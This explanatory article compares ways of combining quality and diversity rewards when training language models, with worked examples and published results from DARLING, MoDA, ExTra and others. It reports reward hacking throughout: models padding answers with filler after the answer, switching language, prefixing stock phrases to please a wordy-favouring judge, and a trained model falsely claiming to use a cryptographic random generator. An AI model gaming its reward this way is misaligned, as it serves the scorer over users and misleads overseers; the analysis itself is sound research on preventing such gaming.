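DQO added a diversity bonus to a quality score, and a model could earn the bonus by writing filler after a correct answer. Several later systems reward difference only if the answer is also good. They combine the two scores in different ways, and each way prevents some kinds of gaming but not others.

### Sums, products and gates

Suppose a judge scores suggestions for how the town library could attract more visitors. The judge rates the quality of each one from 0 to 1, and a program measures how far its embedding is from the others'. "Open later in the evening" gets 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for distance. "Lend out sewing machines" gets 0.8 and 0.6, and "Ethanol boils at 78 degrees" gets 0 and 1. A fourth answer suggests lending out sewing machines and then adds a paragraph about volcanoes. The judge overlooks the added paragraph and gives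 the answer 0.8 for quality, but its distance is 0.9 because the embedding covers the whole text.

The table shows what each answer would earn. In the gated rows, distance counts only if quality is at least 0.5.

| Reward | Open later | Sewing machines | Sewing machines and volcanoes | Ethanol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality + distance | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Quality + 10 × distance | 2.8 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
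| Quality × distance | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Gated sum | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Gated sum, distance capped at 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Gated sum, minus 0.5 for excess length | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

If the reward adds quality and distance, nonsense scores poorly only while the weight on distance is small. Multiplying them gives an answer with zero quality no reward at any weight, but a mediocre answer can still beat a good one by being more distant. An answer with quality 0.4 and distance 0.9 earns 0.36, while one with quality 0.8 and distance 0.4 earns 0.32. Multiplication also fails when quality scores are negative, and many reward models can give negative scores. An answer with quality −2 earns −2 at a distance of 1 but −0.4 at a distance of 0.2, so the model earns more by repeating its bad answers.

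A gate excludes nonsense without this problem, but an answer that barely passes still gets the full distance bonus. Neither a product nor a gate stops the volcano paragraph from earning the bonus, because the judge didn't detect it. Capping the bonus removes the paragraph's advantage over the genuine new idea but still leaves it ahead of the ordinary one. A length penalty works if the filler is long enough to trigger it.

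### A classifier in place of a distance

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DARLING, a method that sets each answer's reward to its quality times its diversity. Instead of embedding distance, DARLING uses a trained classifier to determine whether two answers say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it.

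Suppose eight answers recommend a city, with five for Tokyo and one each for Hanoi, Budapest and Lima. A Tokyo answer differs from three of the other seven, so its diversity is 0.43, while Hanoi's is 1. If the reward model gives every answer an 8, each Tokyo answer gets a reward of 3.4 and Hanoi gets 8.

A yes-or-no judgement caps the diversity score. An answer about volcanoes differs from the Tokyo answers but scores no higher on diversity than Hanoi does, so the model gains nothing by moving further from the topic. But the classifier doesn't judge whether a difference is useful, so gibberish would also get a diversity of 1, and only the quality score would count against it.

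The classifier learned from human judgements of whether two answers were equivalent, and it agreed with people on 78% of 100 pairs it hadn't seen. Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table shows how many distinct answers each version gave per prompt and how language-model judges rated its creative writing:

| Training reward | Distinct answers | EQ-Bench writing rating | Arena-Hard writing win rate |
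|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 636 | 7.1% |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 659 | 61.1% |
| Quality + classifier | 5.23 | – | 69.2% |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 5.49 | 905 | 68.8% |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the model's variety, while DARLING kept it and improved the writing more. Adding the quality and diversity scores worked almost as well as multiplying them. Li and colleagues had put the two scores on a common scale before adding them, so the main advantage of multiplying may be that nobody has to choose a weight.

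The result also depends on a change to GRPO, which normally divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. DARLING leaves out this division, which magnifies tiny differences that are mostly noise when eight answers get nearly the same quality score. With the division restored, the model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. In quality-only training, removing the division raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28. The classifier therefore helped in both cases, but much more without the division.

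The count of distinct answers isn't an independent check, because the program that counted them learned from the same human labels as DARLING's classifier and may make the same mistakes. The writing scores are better evidence, since the judges were not the reward model used in training. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports smaller gains from DARLING on another model, Qwen3-8B. Mean pairwise embedding distance rose from 0.13 to about 0.2, and average accuracy on seven general tests either stayed level or fell by five points, depending on the training prompts. But that paper presents a rival method, and its version of DARLING may be less carefully tuned than the original.

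### Rewarding unusual word sequences

Li and colleagues also tried a measure of diversity that takes less compute, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in its group. On general prompts, the model wrote about as well with this measure as with DARLING, but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers.

On competition mathematics, the model gamed the measure by switching to another language or writing about how hard the problem was. In one example, it gave its final answer, 8, then discussed the tough parts, what it had learned and how it would rate the difficulty. None of this helps solve the problem, but it adds many word sequences that other solutions don't contain.

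The reward multiplied diversity by correctness, so a wrong answer received no reward. This didn't prevent padding. Checking the final answer hadn't prevented it with DQO either. The model solved 22.5% of problems on one attempt, compared with 23.4% after training for correctness alone.

DARLING reached 26.9% on the same problems with a classifier trained to recognise different solution strategies. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. The classifier may have resisted padding because remarks after the answer don't change how a solution works. But this experiment compared the classifier only with word sequences, not with embedding distance, so the evidence that filler can raise embedding distance comes from DQO.

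### Embedding distance behind a gate

The system in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, does reward embedding distance. It gives one model six instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and collects an answer to the same prompt under each. The reward for an answer is

quality term + 100 × gate × distance − penalties

where distance is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five answers. The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The penalties are for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults.

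The threshold differs from prompt to prompt. Before training, the reward model scores five answers from the original model, and then

threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

where α is a constant. If the scores are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. An answer can therefore pass with a score below the original model's average of 7. After that, an extra 0.02 of cosine distance is worth a whole point, while the quality term levels off as the score rises. The gate thus sets a minimum standard and leaves a strong incentive to be different.

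When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different shades before this training and 40 afterwards. The next table shows the results without the gate. Accuracy is the average on seven general tests, and distance is the mean pairwise cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Training reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
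| None | 62.9% | – | 0.132 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Distance only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, distance weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, distance weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, distance weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

When distance was the only reward, the answers' embeddings ended up almost at right angles to each other, about as random vectors would, and the model could barely answer test questions. A reward that added distance to quality, with a large weight on distance, failed in the same way. MoDA also uses a weight of 100 but reached 71.6% accuracy, which is strong evidence that the gate matters. The drawback, also shown in the table, is that the gated answers were far less spread out.

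MoDA's distance is 0.482 in the main results but 0.257 in the ablation, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The ablation models trained for half as long, which might account for it, but MoDA's accuracy without roles is 73.2% in both.

MoDA also did well on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that call for varied answers. Mean distance rose from 0.22 to 0.47, and the quality score rose from 4.58 to 5.47. A version trained to reason before answering reached a mean distance of 0.80, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The score rewards several distinct good answers, so useful variety should have raised it. On another set of open-ended prompts, this version's distance reached 0.91. The quality figure reported beside it is accuracy on the general tests without roles, which doesn't measure whether the open-ended answers made sense.

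### Rewarding only correct answers

Mathematics allows a stricter gate, because a program can check the final answer. *ExTra* gives a correct answer a bonus of

1 − highest cosine similarity to another answer

and a wrong answer no bonus. The comparison covers the rest of the group and up to six recent correct answers to the same problem.

The bonus is added after GRPO standardises the correctness scores. If all six answers to an easy problem are correct, their standardised scores are all zero, so the model can learn only from the bonus. Adding the bonus before standardising would distort its size. For example, if a group consisted of two correct answers with bonuses of 0.10 and 0.12, standardising the totals would turn them into −1 and +1, the same gap as between a wrong answer and a right one.

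Compared with ordinary GRPO, the novelty bonus raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full system, which also restarts from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. Replacing embedding distance with a measure based on four-word sequences lowered the share solved at least once to 68.2%.

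Even with a correctness gate, too large a bonus can reduce accuracy. Multiplying the bonus by five cut the full system's accuracy to 41.6%, below that of GRPO, possibly because a large bonus favours risky methods. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is 1 plus the bonus. A standard method succeeds 90% of the time and has a bonus of 0.05, while an unusual one succeeds half the time and has a bonus of 0.3. Their average rewards are 0.95 and 0.65. With the bonus multiplied by five, the averages become 1.13 and 1.25, so training would favour the method that fails more often.

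Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, combined the same kind of gate with a cap. Their reward is

correctness + λ · min(diversity, σ), with the second term only for correct answers

Here σ caps how much diversity can count, and λ shrinks during training so that the model explores early and concentrates on accuracy later. Diversity is either how few word sequences the solutions share or the fraction of a solution's formulas that no other solution in the group contains. Neither measure uses embeddings.

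They also tried giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones. In both cases, answers became extremely long, because longer text scored as more diverse, and test accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty kept answers shorter, but wrong answers could still earn the bonus and accuracy didn't recover. Neither problem appeared when only correct answers could earn the bonus.

This result also weakens the theoretical argument by Hu and colleagues that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof relies on the bonus being a sum of changes in diversity as the answer grows, but those changes add up to the diversity of the finished answer. A wrong answer can therefore outscore a correct one. If λ is 2, a wrong answer with diversity 0.9 scores 1.8 and a correct one with diversity 0.1 scores 1.2. The standard theorem avoids this by requiring the quantity to have the same value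 at every end point. Diversity doesn't meet that condition, so the protection against diverse wrong answers comes from the gate and the cap.

With both measures of diversity combined, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.1% on mathematics, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO baseline, and 58.8% on other tests, compared with 55.2%. Word-sequence diversity helped here, although it had backfired in Li and colleagues' experiment. The cap and the shrinking weight may explain the difference, since they limit how much padding can increase the reward.

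### A word game instead of a distance

Deshpande and colleagues trained a language model to give Codenames clues, rewarding it when a clue led a second language model, the guesser, to the right words. The reward used no distance measure, and the guesser stayed fixed while the clue-giving model learned.

An unrelated clue gets zero reward on average. Suppose a board has T targets and N other words, and the clue is so unhelpful that the guesser picks g words at random. On average, the guesser will pick a fraction g/(T + N) of the targets and the same fraction of the other words. The reward is the first fraction minus the second, so it averages zero. Padding doesn't help either, because a clue is a single word.

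The game doesn't require much originality, however. Each board combines words from two topics, such as "tide", "wave" and "salt" for the ocean. On most boards, "ocean" would be an excellent clue. The reward also doesn't discourage repetition, since the same good clue earns full credit every time.

The results fit this description. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains in creativity were small, with its score for long stories, for example, rising from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. The model also got worse at a word-grouping puzzle, where it reasoned for longer and more often broke the rule that each word belongs to one group.

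The two smaller models didn't lose creativity on every measure. Of the 23 measures, 14 rose for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The clearest loss was in variety. Across 100 lists of unrelated words, the share of different words fell from 20% to 10% in the smallest model and from 16% to 11% in the middle one, but rose from 26% to 28% in the largest.

It isn't clear that the game caused these changes, because Deshpande and colleagues didn't compare the game with similar training on another task. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning or the reasoning format may explain part of the effect. Language models graded the answers on many of the benchmarks.

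### When the judge is wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that the gate works only if its judge is reliable. A program can check that 110 is the right number of coins, even if it ignores the text that follows, but it can't check in the same way whether a story is good or a research idea is worth pursuing. Developers most want originality in these open-ended tasks, where they have to rely on a reward model that may be wrong. The judge in the Conditional DAT was even weaker, because it used the same embeddings as the novelty score.

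MoDA shows how this can go wrong even with a separate judge. Its reward model tends to score wordy answers higher. During training, GLM-4-9B, a model from another developer, learned to open its answers with pointless phrases such as "As a model", and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the phrases brought the score back to about 3.3, so they accounted for less than half of the loss. The length penalty applied only above 512 tokens (words or word fragments), so short phrases like these can easily avoid it.

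Despite the gate, the same model often answered in the wrong language, and the team had to increase the language penalty at least a hundredfold. A language penalty blocks this, but a model can still change its style, invent names or add a fictional setting. When asked for a rum cocktail, the Qwen version of MoDA suggested a mojito and five drinks with names such as "The Midnight Mallard". Three of those five were mixtures of dark rum, pineapple juice and lime juice. The original model did no better. It suggested a piña colada three times and a margarita, which is normally made with tequila, three times.

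DARLING's published examples raise a similar concern. Before training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked 53 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. After training, it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of those four answers claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random-number generator, which a model that only writes text doesn't have. Training with the reward model evidently hadn't removed this false explanation. When told to name one shop that sells wallets and not to explain the choice, the trained model still gave its reasons each time.

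Despite these examples, DARLING's output scored better on writing tests judged by two other language models. A model that had only learned to exploit flaws in its own reward model would be unlikely to improve so much with both judges. The judges could still share a weakness, such as a preference for elaborate prose, so ratings by people would be a better test.

Developers can also use disagreement between judges during training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with image generators. Training a generator to produce readable words on a shop sign had led to legible text in noisy, blurry pictures. The method ranks each picture within its batch under the training reward and under two other reward models. If a picture beats 95% of the batch on legibility but only 30% and 40% under the other two, which average 35%, its disagreement score is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The method penalises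 the generator for drifting from a reference copy of itself only on the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest scores. It occasionally replaces the reference copy with a more recent one so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress.

GARDO also gives extra credit for diversity, but only to high-quality pictures, and it keeps the credit too small to lift a below-average picture's score above average. The same approach could work for text if the judges have different flaws. If they all favor long answers, they will all rank a padded answer high, and the disagreement score won't flag it.
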